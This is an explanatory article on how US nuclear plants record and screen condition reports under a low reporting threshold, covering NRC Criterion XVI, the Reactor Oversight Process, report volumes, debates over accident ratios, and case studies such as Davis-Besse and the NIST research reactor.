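# Low-threshold condition reporting in nuclear corrective action programs

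## Corrective action programs and the rule behind them

A corrective action program (CAP) is the system a US nuclear power plant uses to record and rank its problems, look for their causes, fix them and track the fixes to completion. Every commercial reactor site runs one. Federal rules have required plants to find and correct quality problems since 1970, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects reactors, checks how well they do it. Many of the recorded problems are minor. Plants expect every worker to report any problem they notice, even a doubtful one, without first proving that it matters. The industry calls this a low threshold.

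Suppose a mechanic sees a damp patch on the concrete under a pump. It might be condensation, spillage from a mop bucket, or the first sign of a leaking shaft seal. At a typical US plant, the mechanic does not have to find out which. The mechanic is expected to call the control room if the water is spreading or could reach other equipment, and in any case to file a condition report, a short database entry on what they saw, where and when. (Some plants call it an issue report, an action request or a notification.) Wiping the floor and walking on is the wrong response because, without a report, nobody could discover that the patch had come back three times in a month.

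After someone reports a condition, other people decide how serious it is, who owns it, how far to look for a cause and when the fix is complete. The licensee, the company that holds the NRC license to operate the plant, is responsible for the whole process. The NRC staff's review guidance for a different kind of licensee, companies that hold large stocks of uranium hexafluoride, divides a corrective action program along similar lines: setting policies and procedures, identifying and reporting issues, classifying their significance and analyzing their causes, taking corrective actions, and assessing whether the actions and the program worked.

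### Criterion XVI

The legal basis for corrective action programs is Criterion XVI, "Corrective Action", which is three sentences long. It is one of eighteen quality assurance criteria in Appendix B to Part 50 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The current wording is in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the code.

Appendix B applies only to activities that affect the safety-related functions of structures, systems and components, the ones that prevent or mitigate accidents that could put the public at undue risk. Those activities range from design and purchasing to operation, maintenance and repair. A leaking pump seal therefore comes under Criterion XVI if the pump feeds emergency cooling water to the reactor, but not if it supplies the sinks in an office building. The plant wants a report in both cases, partly because a mechanic passing through may not know which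 kind of pump it is.

The first sentence of Criterion XVI requires the licensee to establish measures to assure that conditions adverse to quality (CAQs) are "promptly identified and corrected". It lists failures, malfunctions, deficiencies, deviations, defective items and nonconformances, but the words "such as" before the list make it open-ended. The leaking seal on the emergency pump is a CAQ even if the pump still delivers its full flow. So is a bolt of the wrong grade of steel in a safety valve. The criterion sets no number of days for "promptly". Because it requires identification as well as correction, a plant can fall short by never noticing a leak or by noticing it and doing nothing.

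For a significant condition adverse to quality (SCAQ), the licensee must also determine the cause and take corrective action "to preclude repetition", which the industry calls a corrective action to preclude repetition (CAPR). A plant can fix an ordinary leaking seal by replacing it, but if the leak is a significant condition, the plant must also find out why the seal failed, perhaps because the installation instructions gave the wrong torque, and correct the cause.

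Criterion XVI does not define "significant" or give an example, and plants set the threshold in their own procedures. Some cases are clearly significant. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that boric acid from leaking reactor coolant had corroded a cavity through more than six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin stainless steel lining still held the pressure there. Workers had seen and recorded boric acid deposits on the lid during earlier refueling shutdowns, but the plant had not traced them to their source.

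Criterion XVI ends by requiring the licensee to document the significant condition, its cause and the action taken, and to report them to "appropriate levels of management". It does not explicitly require a written record of an ordinary CAQ, but other parts of Appendix B partly fill this gap. Criterion XV calls for procedures to document and segregate nonconforming parts, as appropriate, and Criterion XVII calls for records sufficient to furnish evidence of activities affecting quality.

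None of this creates a duty to report trivial matters. The criterion does not mention condition reports, thresholds, or workers in general. Criterion I of Appendix B describes the people who identify quality problems as those who perform quality assurance functions, and it requires that they have enough authority and enough independence from cost and schedule to do so. This seems to describe specialists who check, audit and inspect, rather than workers such as a pipefitter who reports a puddle.

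Low-threshold reporting came from industry standards, plant procedures and the expectations of NRC inspectors. Plants understandably came to treat it as the practical way to comply with the rule, since a licensee cannot promptly correct a condition it has not heard about, and the person who first sees the condition is often in no position to judge its importance. If workers reported only what they knew to be a condition adverse to quality, the plant would miss those that looked harmless at first, such as a leak mistaken for condensation.

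Plant procedures can also turn a voluntary practice into something closer to an obligation. Criterion V requires licensees to follow documented instructions or procedures for activities affecting quality. Once a plant's procedure for safety-related work calls for a condition report, failing to write one can become a compliance problem, even if the unreported condition is minor.

Appendix B refers to "the applicant" throughout, but its requirements still apply after the applicant receives its license, according to a footnote reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Appendix B to Part 50*.

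The federal government has amended Appendix B several times since 1970, most recently in March 2026, and its Criterion XVI applies to the plants now running. On July 1, 2026, the NRC proposed a wide revision of its reactor rules that includes an optional, "internationally aligned" quality assurance framework (NRC, 2026). The proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would add an Appendix T that applicants who meet certain conditions could use instead of Appendix B. Appendix T would grade quality requirements by how much each item contributes to safety and risk. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* explains that Appendix B would remain for everyone else. It also reports that the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, aims for the Commission to review a final rule around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

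### From a quality rule to a single program

The Atomic Energy Commission issued Appendix B on June 27, 1970, while utilities were ordering and building reactors in large numbers. The text reflects that construction, with criteria on purchasing, welding and the inspection of delivered goods. The NRC, the commission's successor, took over the rule in January 1975.

The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on March 28, 1979, pushed the industry toward learning from its own small failures. A relief valve stuck open, the operators misread what was happening, and part of the Unit 2 reactor core melted. The same kind of valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse in September 1977, and the operators there had made a similar mistake, though the core was not damaged. Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed both reactors, had urged new instructions for operators, but these had not reached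 Three Mile Island before the accident. A commission appointed by President Carter and chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny called on the industry to set its own standards of excellence and to gather and study operating experience from all plants.

The utilities responded in December 1979 by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a private body based in Atlanta. INPO writes performance standards, sends teams of experienced staff to evaluate each plant, and circulates lessons from events at one plant to the others. Unlike the NRC, INPO cannot fine a plant or shut it down, but it can ask for more than the law requires. Its influence works through the chief executives of the member companies, who see how their plants compare with the rest. INPO keeps its plant evaluations confidential, so outsiders can see that the industry adopted low thresholds but not how much INPO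 contributed to the change.

For some time after that, a plant was likely to have several separate systems for recording deficiencies. The quality department had nonconformance reports for parts that failed to meet specification, maintenance had work requests, and radiation protection and security each had their own incident forms. Each system had its own threshold and owner. The mechanic with the damp patch had to pick the right form before anyone would look at the problem, and a manager who wanted to know whether seals were failing across the plant had to search several sets of files. During the late 1980s and the 1990s, most plants merged these systems into one program with one kind of report, though each company moved at its own pace. The merger made a low threshold workable because workers had only one kind of report to file and the sorting came afterwards. But it also put reports on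 emergency pumps and office plumbing in the same queue, often thousands a year, and the plant had to pick out the ones to which Criterion XVI applied.

The NRC also put more pressure on plants in those years. Three Mile Island had led it to create the Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance, which graded each plant every 12 to 24 months, and in the late 1980s its senior managers began to keep a "Watch List" of troubled plants. According to the NRC's *Reactor oversight process basis document* (2024), a plant on the list usually faced a shutdown of one to two years to fix its problems, at a possible cost of $250 million to $500 million. The same document describes ineffective problem identification and resolution, including poor root-cause analysis, as a common theme among past problem plants. The risk of being listed would have given companies good reason to invest in their corrective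 action programs, though the document does not claim that they did so for that reason.

### The Reactor Oversight Process

By the late 1990s the industry, Congress and members of the public were complaining that NRC assessments were subjective and unpredictable, and that NRC regional offices judged similar problems differently. The NRC replaced the old reviews with the Reactor Oversight Process (ROP), its current program for inspecting and grading operating reactors. The basis document dates the start to April 2, 2000, but the NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), a staff paper for the Commission, gives April 1.

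The ROP draws on performance indicators, which are counts and measurements that licensees report against fixed thresholds, and on findings by NRC inspectors. The NRC uses both to assess seven areas it calls cornerstones, including the events that can start an accident, the systems that respond to one, and the barriers that contain radioactive material. Some inspectors visit from regional offices, while resident inspectors are stationed permanently at a plant and can read new condition reports and go look at the equipment. In their 2026 paper, the NRC staff proposed changes that would cut direct inspection hours by 38 percent when combined with changes the Commission had already approved. They assumed that at least two resident inspectors would remain at every operating site. They also wrote that the proposed change in how inspectors screen issues would not affect the requirement that licensees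 correct the noncompliances inspectors find.

Each finding gets a color for its safety significance, from Green (very low) through White and Yellow to Red. Where the risk can be calculated, the color depends on how much the problem raises the core damage frequency, which is the estimated yearly chance of an accident that damages the reactor core. In the NRC basis document, White covers increases of up to about 1 in 100,000 per year, Yellow up to 1 in 10,000, and Red anything beyond that. The staff set these thresholds for the indicators by varying the relevant input in existing plant risk models until the core damage frequency had risen by the chosen amount. In calculating a finding's risk, the NRC assumes that its root cause would stay uncorrected and similar failures would keep happening at the same rate, so the color in effect measures the risk the problem would pose if the plant's corrective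 action program did not work.

As long as a plant's results stay Green, the NRC performs only its baseline inspections, and the licensee has, in the basis document's words, "maximum flexibility" to manage its own corrective actions. The NRC therefore never responds individually to most small problems. The plant handles them in its CAP, which the NRC inspects mainly under Inspection Procedure 71152.

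Inspectors also look for the organizational cause of a finding. The NRC recognizes three cross-cutting areas, where a weakness can affect every cornerstone: human performance, problem identification and resolution, and a safety-conscious work environment, in which people can raise concerns without fear of retaliation. The NRC divides each area into cross-cutting aspects, which are more specific organizational traits. If a safety pump failed because several people had walked past a leak and none had written it up, the inspector could trace the finding to an aspect of problem identification. One of these aspects describes an organization whose corrective action program has a low threshold for identifying issues. The phrase "low threshold" therefore appears in NRC inspection guidance, where it describes a trait inspectors look for and not a legal requirement.

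When enough findings at one plant share an aspect, the NRC can open a cross-cutting issue there. It is doubtful that this gives much warning. In 2014 the NRC staff reviewed the data, concluded that such issues had not been a precursor to declining performance, and revised the criteria to loosen the link between findings and cross-cutting issues. The designers of the ROP had assumed that a plant where people were afraid to speak up would keep having problems until an indicator crossed its threshold or a baseline inspection caught them, so the NRC did not need to assess safety culture separately. Events at Davis-Besse cast doubt on that assumption. In 2004, two years after workers found the cavity there, the Commission told the staff to address safety culture more fully, and the staff revised the ROP to do so in 2006.

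Before the ROP began, the Commission had also seen that managers would learn to record fewer problems if inspectors counted every recorded problem against the plant. In June 1999, when it approved the pilot program, the Commission directed the staff to consider how to treat problems that licensees find themselves, so as not to discourage an aggressive search for them. It also told the staff to stop studying ways to calculate the combined risk of many minor problems, but asked for an assessment process robust enough to catch the breakdown of a whole corrective action program. This left the plants largely responsible for judging the combined significance of their minor problems.

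## What workers report, and how small a problem counts

Each plant's procedures set out who may write a condition report, what goes into it and who must be told of the problem first. The details vary, but NRC inspectors look for much the same things at every site. They follow the NRC's Inspection Procedure 71152, *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R)* (2026), whose current version took effect on September 1, 2026. Plant managers can read it to see what inspectors will look for.

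### Writing the report

An appendix to the procedure lists questions that inspectors may ask workers, including whether anyone at the site, such as a contractor or security officer, can enter an issue. The NRC does not require a particular answer, but a plant that shut contractors out would miss much of what they see. During a refueling outage, when a plant stops its reactor for some weeks to replace part of the fuel, it brings in hundreds of temporary workers, who open pumps, tanks and pipes that nobody looks into while the reactor runs. A contract welder without a login can still ask a plant employee to write the report, but that employee will not have seen the problem.

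The NRC expects people to identify issues "completely, accurately, and in a timely manner". It tells inspectors to watch for shortcomings such as a string of reports with too little relevant detail for control room operators to make cautious decisions about the equipment. If the mechanic from the earlier example writes only "water under pump", readers can't tell which pump it was, how much water there was, or whether it was still coming. A useful entry might read: "About a quart of clear water under the shaft seal of emergency cooling pump B, Tuesday 10:40. One drip every five seconds. Pump in standby. Wiped the floor, called the control room at 10:45." With the drip rate, an engineer can compare the leak with what the design allows, and the next person who walks past can tell whether it has grown.

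The useful entry leaves out the leak's cause, its severity and how to fix it. A mechanic who knows these things can add them, but a guess can do harm. If the mechanic writes "condensation", a busy reader may close the report because of that word. Writing "water, source unknown" makes it clear that the source still has to be found.

The NRC's list also includes a question about whether a supervisor must approve each entry and, if so, whether this affects what people report. Approval can help because a supervisor can add a missing equipment number or notice that nobody has called the control room. But the supervisor may also be responsible for the problem, or for the schedule it would disrupt, and a worker who expects an argument may not file the report. A plant can get most of the benefit without giving the supervisor a veto by sending them a copy once the report is in the system.

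Neither Criterion XVI nor the inspection procedure contains a rule for or against anonymous reports, so each plant decides this too. An anonymous report is better than none, but it is harder to use because nobody can call the mechanic back to ask whether the water was warm, which would point to the pump, or cold, which would point to a sweating pipe. The mechanic also gives up the chance to hear what came of the report. A worker who fears a particular manager may be better off with a confidential channel such as an employee concerns program, whose staff know the worker's name but keep it from line management.

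When a deficiency affects how a safety system performs, the NRC expects staff to promptly tell the operators in the main control room, who then assess operability, meaning whether the system can still do its required job. The plant's technical specifications, the part of its license that sets operating limits, may give the operators a fixed time to restore the equipment or begin shutting down the reactor. The limit is commonly 72 hours for one of two redundant sets of emergency cooling pumps and valves. Operators can't track that time or take other precautions if the report is sitting unread in a queue. A mechanic who suspects that a pump is inoperable therefore phones the control room first and writes the report afterwards, without needing to be sure.

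### The low threshold

Cross-cutting aspect P.1 in the NRC's *Aspects Within the Cross-Cutting Areas* (2019) describes a low threshold: "The organization implements a corrective action program with a low threshold for identifying issues." The rest of P.1 is about individuals and contains the words on completeness, accuracy and timeliness quoted above. NRC staff, industry representatives and members of the public developed the underlying language in workshops that ended in January 2013, and INPO published the same language for its members.

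P.1 contains no number and no list of problems too small to report. Inspectors attach it to a finding when it is the primary cause of the failure or the most important contributor, so it usually comes up after something has gone wrong.

A plant needs a much lower threshold for reporting problems than the NRC uses for documenting violations. In *Examples of Minor Issues* (2023), its staff guidance on which issues are minor, the NRC explains that it does not normally document minor violations in inspection reports or take enforcement action on them. The licensee must still correct these violations, so it needs reports of them.

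The invented pairs below illustrate where a plant might set its own reporting threshold. A cautious plant would also want reports on some of the cases in the right-hand column.

| Worth a report | Probably not |
|---|---|
| Water under a pump, source unknown | Water the mechanic has just spilled from a bucket and mopped up |
| A gauge within its limits, but closer to them than last month | A gauge at its usual reading, well within its limits |
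| Scaffolding that touches a small pipe on a safety system (call the control room as well) | Scaffolding that stands as far from the pipe as the procedure requires |
| A torque wrench that fails its calibration check after a job | A wrench overdue for its check, which the tool room refuses to issue |
| A procedure step that nobody can carry out as written | A misspelling that could not mislead anyone |
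| A dead lamp on a route that operators use in an emergency | A dead lamp in an office |

In most of the right-hand cases, the worker knows everything that happened, or a safeguard has worked. For example, the overdue wrench never left the tool room, so it affected nothing. The wrench that failed its check after a job puts in doubt every bolt tightened with it since its last good check, and some of those bolts may be on safety equipment. Workers can sort most such cases without knowing any reactor physics, and when they can't, the low threshold means that they write the report.

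### How many reports come in

The performance indicators that licensees send to the NRC do not include the number of condition reports, and public totals are scarce. The condition report numbers listed in an inspection report can give a rough estimate. For the NRC's *South Texas Project, Units 1 and 2* (2020), inspectors sampled about 170 condition reports from the two-reactor site and concluded that the plant was documenting problems at an "appropriately low threshold". Each report's number consists of a year and what looks like a running count. The highest counts in the sample are 15,029 for 2018, 12,401 for 2019 and, with two months of the year left, 11,265 for 2020.

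If South Texas numbers its reports in order from each January, it opened at least that many. A self-assessment from July 2019 fits this reading, since its number, 7,019, is a little over halfway to the highest number for that year. The inspectors sampled more than 40 reports from 2018 and more than 60 from 2019, so the highest numbers are probably close to the true totals. That would mean between 6,000 and 8,000 reports per reactor per year.

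A hypothetical plant with 800 staff and 8,000 reports a year gets about 22 reports a day, or 10 per worker per year. Individual rates can differ widely from that average. If 150 operators and technicians write half the reports, they write about 27 each, and the other 650 people write about 6 each. Some people will write none, which is unremarkable for one accountant but more worrying for a whole maintenance crew. The NRC tells inspectors that a lack of self-identified issues in one part of the organization may point to a problem with its reporting threshold.

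If each report takes an hour to write and give a first reading, the plant's 8,000 reports a year take up about four people's working time. If each report then leads to another nine hours of work on average, the total is 80,000 hours, the working time of forty people, or one in twenty of the staff. A low threshold therefore takes a lot of staff time only if the plant puts a lot of work into every report.

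### The argument for reporting small things

The first reason for the low threshold is that serious accidents are rare. A plant may run for its whole life without one, so instead of waiting for an accident to learn what is wrong, its staff have to learn from the small faults that turn up every day.

Some of those small faults have the same causes as serious ones, or are an early stage of one. At Davis-Besse, boric acid collected on the reactor lid before it corroded a cavity there. A wrong torque value in a maintenance instruction might cause a slow drip at one pump and a failed seal at another. A crew that investigates the drip could correct the instruction before anyone uses it again.

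A mechanic who sees a damp patch on a pump usually cannot tell whether it is harmless. That depends on what the pump has to do in an accident, how much leakage the design allows and whether anyone has seen the same thing before. If mechanics had to judge the patch before reporting it, they would mostly guess that it was harmless. Because most damp patches are harmless, they would usually be right, which would make the habit hard to break.

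The worker should therefore report the observation and leave the judgment to people with more information. This conclusion also depends on a missed problem being much worse than an unnecessary report. An unnecessary report wastes an hour or so of somebody's time, while a missed leak can leave the plant without a pump in an emergency.

Critics mostly attack the claim that small and serious events share causes. Its best-known version comes from Herbert Heinrich of the Travelers Insurance Company, who published *Industrial Accident Prevention* in 1931. He estimated that out of 330 similar accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause a minor injury and 1 causes a major one. Safety trainers drew the numbers as a triangle with the major injury at the tip, and many managers concluded that reducing the accidents at the base would reduce major injuries in proportion.

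There are good reasons to doubt this. Fred Manuele, a safety engineer who reviewed Heinrich's books, pointed out that the records behind the ratio are not available, so nobody can check it. Frank Bird's 1969 analysis of about 1.75 million accident reports from 297 companies gave different numbers, with 600 harmless incidents for each serious injury. The ratio evidently depends on the industry and on what people choose to count. Minor and major accidents can also have different causes, so the rate of minor injuries may indicate little about the risk of a major accident. In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers, and a panel chaired by the former secretary of state James Baker later concluded that BP had mistaken its improving injury rate for a sign that its refining processes were acceptably safe.

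I think the critics are right that small and large events don't occur in a fixed ratio, so having fewer small events doesn't guarantee fewer large ones.

The low threshold depends only on the more modest claim that some kinds of small fault lead to serious ones and that the worker cannot tell which. In 2004, Linda Wright and Tjerk van der Schaaf separated the question of shared causes from that of ratios, and found qualified support for shared causes in data from British railways.

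The Texas City lesson does carry over to what the reports are about. If 7,000 of the invented plant's 8,000 reports were about litter and trip hazards, the total would look healthy even if nobody was writing up relief valves. A manager who took the triangle literally would also have a reason to push the number of small reports down, as though that made the plant safer.

### Why the count is ambiguous

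Condition report numbers at South Texas fell sharply. The inspectors' sample includes number 22,801 from 2017, but its highest number was 15,029 for 2018 and 12,401 for 2019. The plant may have had fewer problems, its workers may have become less willing to report them, or it may have changed what it logged in the series. By 2020 it had a separate procedure for conditions *not* adverse to quality. That procedure was probably fairly new, since it was at revision 2 while the main condition report procedure was at revision 53. The inspectors' favorable verdict was based on the reports they sampled and does not explain the drop.

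Amy Edmondson, an organizational researcher at Harvard, found the same ambiguity in hospitals. In a 1996 paper, she set out to test whether better-run hospital units make fewer drug errors. According to Psych Safety's summary of the paper, *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, she studied eight units from two urban teaching hospitals. Trained investigators looked for drug errors over six months by reviewing charts daily, visiting the units and collecting confidential written reports. Meanwhile, 159 of 289 nurses, physicians and pharmacists returned a survey about their unit's leadership and working relationships. Another researcher, who had not seen the error figures or the survey results, observed the units and ranked them by how openly people discussed mistakes.

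The detected error rate ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days and was higher in the units that staff rated as better run. The rank correlation between errors and the nurse manager's coaching was 0.74, and the correlations with the unit's relationships and perceived performance were about the same. The blind ranking of units by openness matched their ranking by error rate except for one unit.

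Edmondson's explanation for these figures was that staff in the better-led units were more willing to report drug errors, not that good managers cause them. Suppose one unit makes 25 errors and reports 2, while another makes 15 and reports 12. The second unit is safer, but it reports six times as many errors.

Some of the evidence supports her explanation. Among errors that investigators knew of only because someone had volunteered them, the correlation with coaching was 0.79. Among errors that also appeared in the charts, which depend less on candor, it was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Harmful drug reactions that involved no human error were unrelated to how staff rated the unit. But the study covered only eight units, and her more direct measure of willingness to report had a correlation of only 0.55 with error rates, which was also not significant. Edmondson acknowledged that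 her data could not separate the errors people made from the errors investigators detected, so the study does not show that the open units were safer.

A nuclear plant could adapt the comparison between volunteered errors and those in the charts. Suppose the invented plant's reports fall from 8,000 to 6,000 in a year. Some reports follow from events that are hard to overlook, such as an alarm or a pump failing a scheduled test. Others exist only because a worker chose to write them. If the first kind holds steady while the second drops by half, the plant probably has much the same problems as before, with workers reporting fewer of them.

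The hospital result may also apply better to reports of human error than to reports of faulty equipment. A nurse who reports a drug error is often reporting a colleague or herself, while a mechanic who reports a leaking seal usually isn't reporting a person and has less to fear. A mechanic who admits to installing the seal wrongly is in a position closer to the nurse's.

### What keeps people from reporting

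Edmondson found that willingness to report differed between units of the same hospital. She told Harvard Magazine (*Secret Errors Kill*, 2001) that this willingness was a characteristic of small work groups, typically of four to 20 people, and had a lot to do with particular doctors and nurse managers. In the punitive units, managers tended to wear business suits, and one nurse who had made a mistake said, "I was made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad." In the more open units, managers often wore scrubs and talked about their own mistakes. If plants are similar, a site-wide average could look fine even if one maintenance crew had stopped writing reports.

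The NRC gives its inspectors a list of reasons why workers may not report problems, and fear of retaliation is only one of them. Staff who already work too much overtime may not want to raise issues that would add to their work. Others see no point in reporting a problem because they saw the plant handle a related one badly. A skilled mechanic may also tighten a leaking fitting without reporting it, pleased to have saved everyone some trouble, so the plant never learns that the fittings keep coming loose.

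A reactor in Maryland shows what can happen when staff lose faith in a program altogether. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a research reactor there that produces neutrons for experiments, not electricity. On February 3, 2021, operators started it up with a fuel element that was not latched in place, and the element's cladding, the metal that encloses the fuel, was damaged. The NIST Center for Neutron Research (NCNR), which operates the reactor, already had a corrective action program, but in slides from 2023 it described that program as "both ineffective and poorly implemented". The NRC issued a Confirmatory Order, which is legally binding, requiring the center to rebuild the program and keep it as part of its license. Setting up the program was one of the conditions for restarting the reactor, according to *Corrective Action Program at NIST* (Strader, 2024).

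The order could not make people trust the program it required. By the center's account, the old program's failure had led staff to expect the new one to be a paperwork exercise at best and a way for managers to punish them at worst. Years of "loose and fast operation" had also left a feeling that paperwork was not real work. This is management's view of its workforce, unsupported by a survey, and it does not show that a better program would have caught the unlatched element. But it suggests that a new form and database would not have been enough.

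Some of the center's design choices directly address those attitudes. It wanted the reporting threshold to be "as low as reasonably achievable", a phrase its staff would have known from radiation protection, where it applies to doses. It also wanted to separate finding a problem from fixing it whenever possible. Being assigned the repair is a small punishment for reporting a fault, even under a kind manager.

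Strader describes a fault that started small. The reactor has four shim arms, which control the nuclear reaction and drop to stop it. In 2017 the center installed new drives for them. Each drive needs an air gap of roughly 0.04 to 0.06 inches between a magnet and a clutch plate so that its arm can drop fast enough. About three months after installation, the gaps began to close. Staff tightened the set screws, and later modified a shaft and added a new coupling, but the gaps closed again. Eventually one arm failed to drop at all, and an inspection found no gap left. The center opened entry 333 in its new program, and a team traced the trouble to misaligned parts and found a fix that worked on all four drives.

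The first sign of this fault was a change of a few hundredths of an inch, the kind of thing a low threshold is meant to catch. If the center numbers its entries in order, the entry number implies that the program had been opening at least about 165 a year, since it was about two years old when Strader described it. That is a small fraction of the South Texas figure, as one would expect from a small research reactor.

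### Too many reports

The opposite complaint is that too many trivial reports hide the serious ones. The NCNR made this complaint about its own new program, where a "glut of initial entries" and disagreement about the program's purpose threatened to overwhelm the system. The center lacked the resources for a program on the scale of a power plant's, and a shortage of people able to analyze causes was adding to the delays.

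The complaint is reasonable, but whether a lower threshold does harm depends on how many serious problems the extra reports contain. Suppose the invented plant once had a stricter threshold and received 4,000 reports a year, 8 of them about something serious, and that the people reading them recognized 95 percent of the serious ones, or 7.6 a year on average. The plant then lowers its threshold and receives 8,000. If the extra 4,000 include 2 more serious problems, the plant catches more than before as long as its readers recognize more than 76 percent of the 10, so their attention could slip a good deal without harm. But if the extra reports contain only one serious problem every ten years, the readers must still recognize about 94 percent to catch as many as before, and almost any loss of attention makes the plant worse off.

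So a plant needs to know how often a serious problem first came in as a report that looked trivial. It can find out from its own records by tracing each serious problem of the past few years back to the earliest report about it. It is harder to measure how much reviewers' attention falls as the queue grows, but a plant could test this by giving reviewers a few old reports that they have not seen and whose importance the plant already knows.

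Too many reports can also make people stop reporting. Workers whose reports wait for months, or are closed with a stock phrase, conclude that reporting is pointless, starting with the conscientious workers who report the most.

Raising the threshold would shorten the queue, but it would leave the sorting to the mechanic beside the pump, who knows the least about what else has been leaking. The alternative is to accept every report and do little work on most of them, as the NCNR does. In the scheme Strader describes, a minor equipment failure enters at the lowest of four levels and moves up a level if it keeps recurring.

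## How reports are screened and ranked

A plant that accepts every report has to decide quickly how much work each one deserves. At most US plants, a licensed operator in the control room reads a new report within hours and looks for problems that need immediate action. Staff from several departments then classify the report, usually on the next working day, choose a response, and assign it to someone with a due date.

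Four reports from the invented plant that receives 8,000 a year can show how this works. The first is about a burnt-out lamp in a corridor. The second is about a safety-system valve that carries the label of the valve beside it. In the third, a technician reports that the vibration of an emergency cooling pump has been rising for nine months. The fourth is about one of the plant's two emergency generators, which would power the safety systems if the plant lost its connection to the grid. The generator has failed to start in a monthly test for the second time in seven months.

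South Texas divides these steps among several written procedures. The procedures that NRC inspectors reviewed there in 2020 included separate ones for operators' evaluation of reports, for operability and reportability, for screening, and for cause analysis. After screening, reports that describe a condition adverse to quality (CAQ) follow a different procedure from other reports.

### The control room's check

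The shift manager is in charge of the plant during a shift and holds a senior operator's license from the NRC. When a report concerns a safety system, the shift manager decides whether the system is operable. The standard in NRC guidance is a reasonable expectation, not certainty, that the system would do its job. There is no middle category, so without that expectation the system is inoperable, and any time limit in the technical specifications starts to run.

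The lamp report takes a few seconds to screen, unless the lamp lights a route that operators would use in an emergency. The wrong label cannot stop the valve from working, but it may have led someone to open or close the wrong valve. The shift manager sends an operator to check the positions of both valves. If both are correct, the system is operable, and the operator can hang a temporary tag until the new label arrives.

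The pump is harder to rank. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers code for testing safety pumps at nuclear plants sets two limits on vibration. For a typical centrifugal pump, the lower limit is 0.325 inches per second or 2.5 times the pump's own reference value, whichever is less. Above this limit, the plant must test the pump twice as often until it corrects the cause. Above the upper limit, which is 0.70 inches per second or six times the reference value, whichever is less, the pump is inoperable. Suppose this pump's last four quarterly readings were 0.12, 0.17, 0.24 and 0.34 inches per second. The latest reading is above the lower limit and about half the upper one.

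The readings have grown by about 40 percent each quarter. If the damage builds up steadily with time, the vibration will reach the limit of 0.70 in a little over six months, which leaves time to plan a repair. But if the damage builds up only while the pump runs, and the pump runs for just an hour at each test, the vibration would reach the limit after about two more hours of running. The pump might have to run for 30 days after an accident. The shift manager cannot tell from four readings which of these is happening, so he or she calls an engineer.

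The generator needs no such judgment because it didn't start. The usual 72-hour limit applies, though some plants have longer for a generator. Technical specifications also typically require the operators to check within an hour that the lines from the grid are available, and to establish within 24 hours that the other generator does not have the same fault. The second check matters more than usual here because a fault that has recurred may come from something the two generators share, such as a batch of relays or a maintenance instruction.

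The shift manager also decides whether the plant must notify the NRC. *Automating Corrective Action Programs in the Nuclear Industry* (2022) lists duties that may apply, including prompt event notifications, written licensee event reports, and reports of defective parts under Part 21 of the NRC's rules. Nuclearn, which sells software for this kind of work, wrote the guide for the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body that utilities fund. The rule on prompt notification has long set deadlines of one, four or eight hours, depending on the event, and licensees generally have 60 days to submit a written licensee event report.

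A single failed generator usually doesn't require a phone call to the NRC, because the other one can still do the job. But if the engineers find that the same fault had disabled both generators, the plant had lost its emergency power without knowing it and would have to call within hours. If they find firm evidence that the generator had been unable to start for three weeks before the test, the plant exceeded its 72-hour limit and would have to submit a written report. If the cause is a bad relay from a supplier, other plants may have bought the same relay, and Part 21 may apply. Someone therefore has to review reportability again once the cause is known.

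### The screening committee

Some plants have a central committee screen every report, others have coordinators in each department screen the reports in their own area, and some combine the two, according to EPRI. A committee typically includes people from operations, maintenance, engineering and radiation protection. It has to work quickly. The hypothetical plant receives about 32 reports per working day, so at two minutes each the meeting takes just over an hour. With eight people attending, the meetings take about 2,100 working hours a year, roughly the time of one full-time employee.

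The committee's decisions matter much more than the time its meetings take. If it sends 100 reports a year to a 40-hour cause analysis when a simple repair would have been enough, the analyses take twice as many hours as all its meetings. If it orders only a repair for a single report that needed a cause analysis, the emergency generator may fail a third time.

The committee first decides whether the report describes a condition adverse to quality (CAQ), then gives it a significance level on the company's own scale. EPRI describes a common pattern in which the lowest level is for conditions with no bearing on safety, which the plant usually handles outside the corrective action program, and higher levels are for increasingly severe conditions. It gives the usual split as about 80 percent in the lowest level, 19 percent in the middle and 1 percent at the top. At the hypothetical plant, that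 would be 6,400, 1,520 and 80 reports a year. EPRI also says the significance level usually takes more effort and discussion than any other field.

EPRI defines significance as a condition's impact on the plant's reliability, safety, generation or regulatory standing. This puts money and safety on one scale. A fault that shuts down a 1,000-megawatt reactor costs about $1 million a day in lost sales if electricity sells for $40 per megawatt-hour, and any plant would give it a high significance level. The mislabeled valve costs nothing until someone turns it. A committee can rank both sensibly only if it considers each one's possible effect on safety separately from its financial cost.

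When NIST's research reactor, the NCNR, rebuilt its program, it set out to assign its four levels by fixed triggers, "with as little subjectivity as is possible", and to keep the number of decision points small. A trigger might put every emergency generator that fails to start in one of the top two levels. Nobody can then argue such a report down to a lower level on a Monday, when three days of reports have piled up. But triggers only cover problems that somebody thought of in advance, so a plant also needs people who can raise the level of a report that matches no trigger but still looks wrong.

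Outsiders cannot easily tell how often committees misclassify reports. NRC inspectors reviewed a sample of 170 reports at South Texas and found that the plant had correctly decided in each case whether the condition was adverse to quality. Even if the sample had been random, that result would be compatible with an error rate of up to about 1.7 percent, which would mean about 200 misclassified reports a year at a site that receives 12,000. Inspectors also tend to choose reports about important equipment, which committees probably read with more care.

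After setting the level, the committee chooses one of roughly four responses. It can ask for an analysis of the cause, order a repair without one, record the report only so that staff can count it with similar ones, or close it because nothing more needs doing. The response usually follows from the level, but EPRI notes that managers sometimes choose a deeper investigation than the level calls for to stop a recurring problem.

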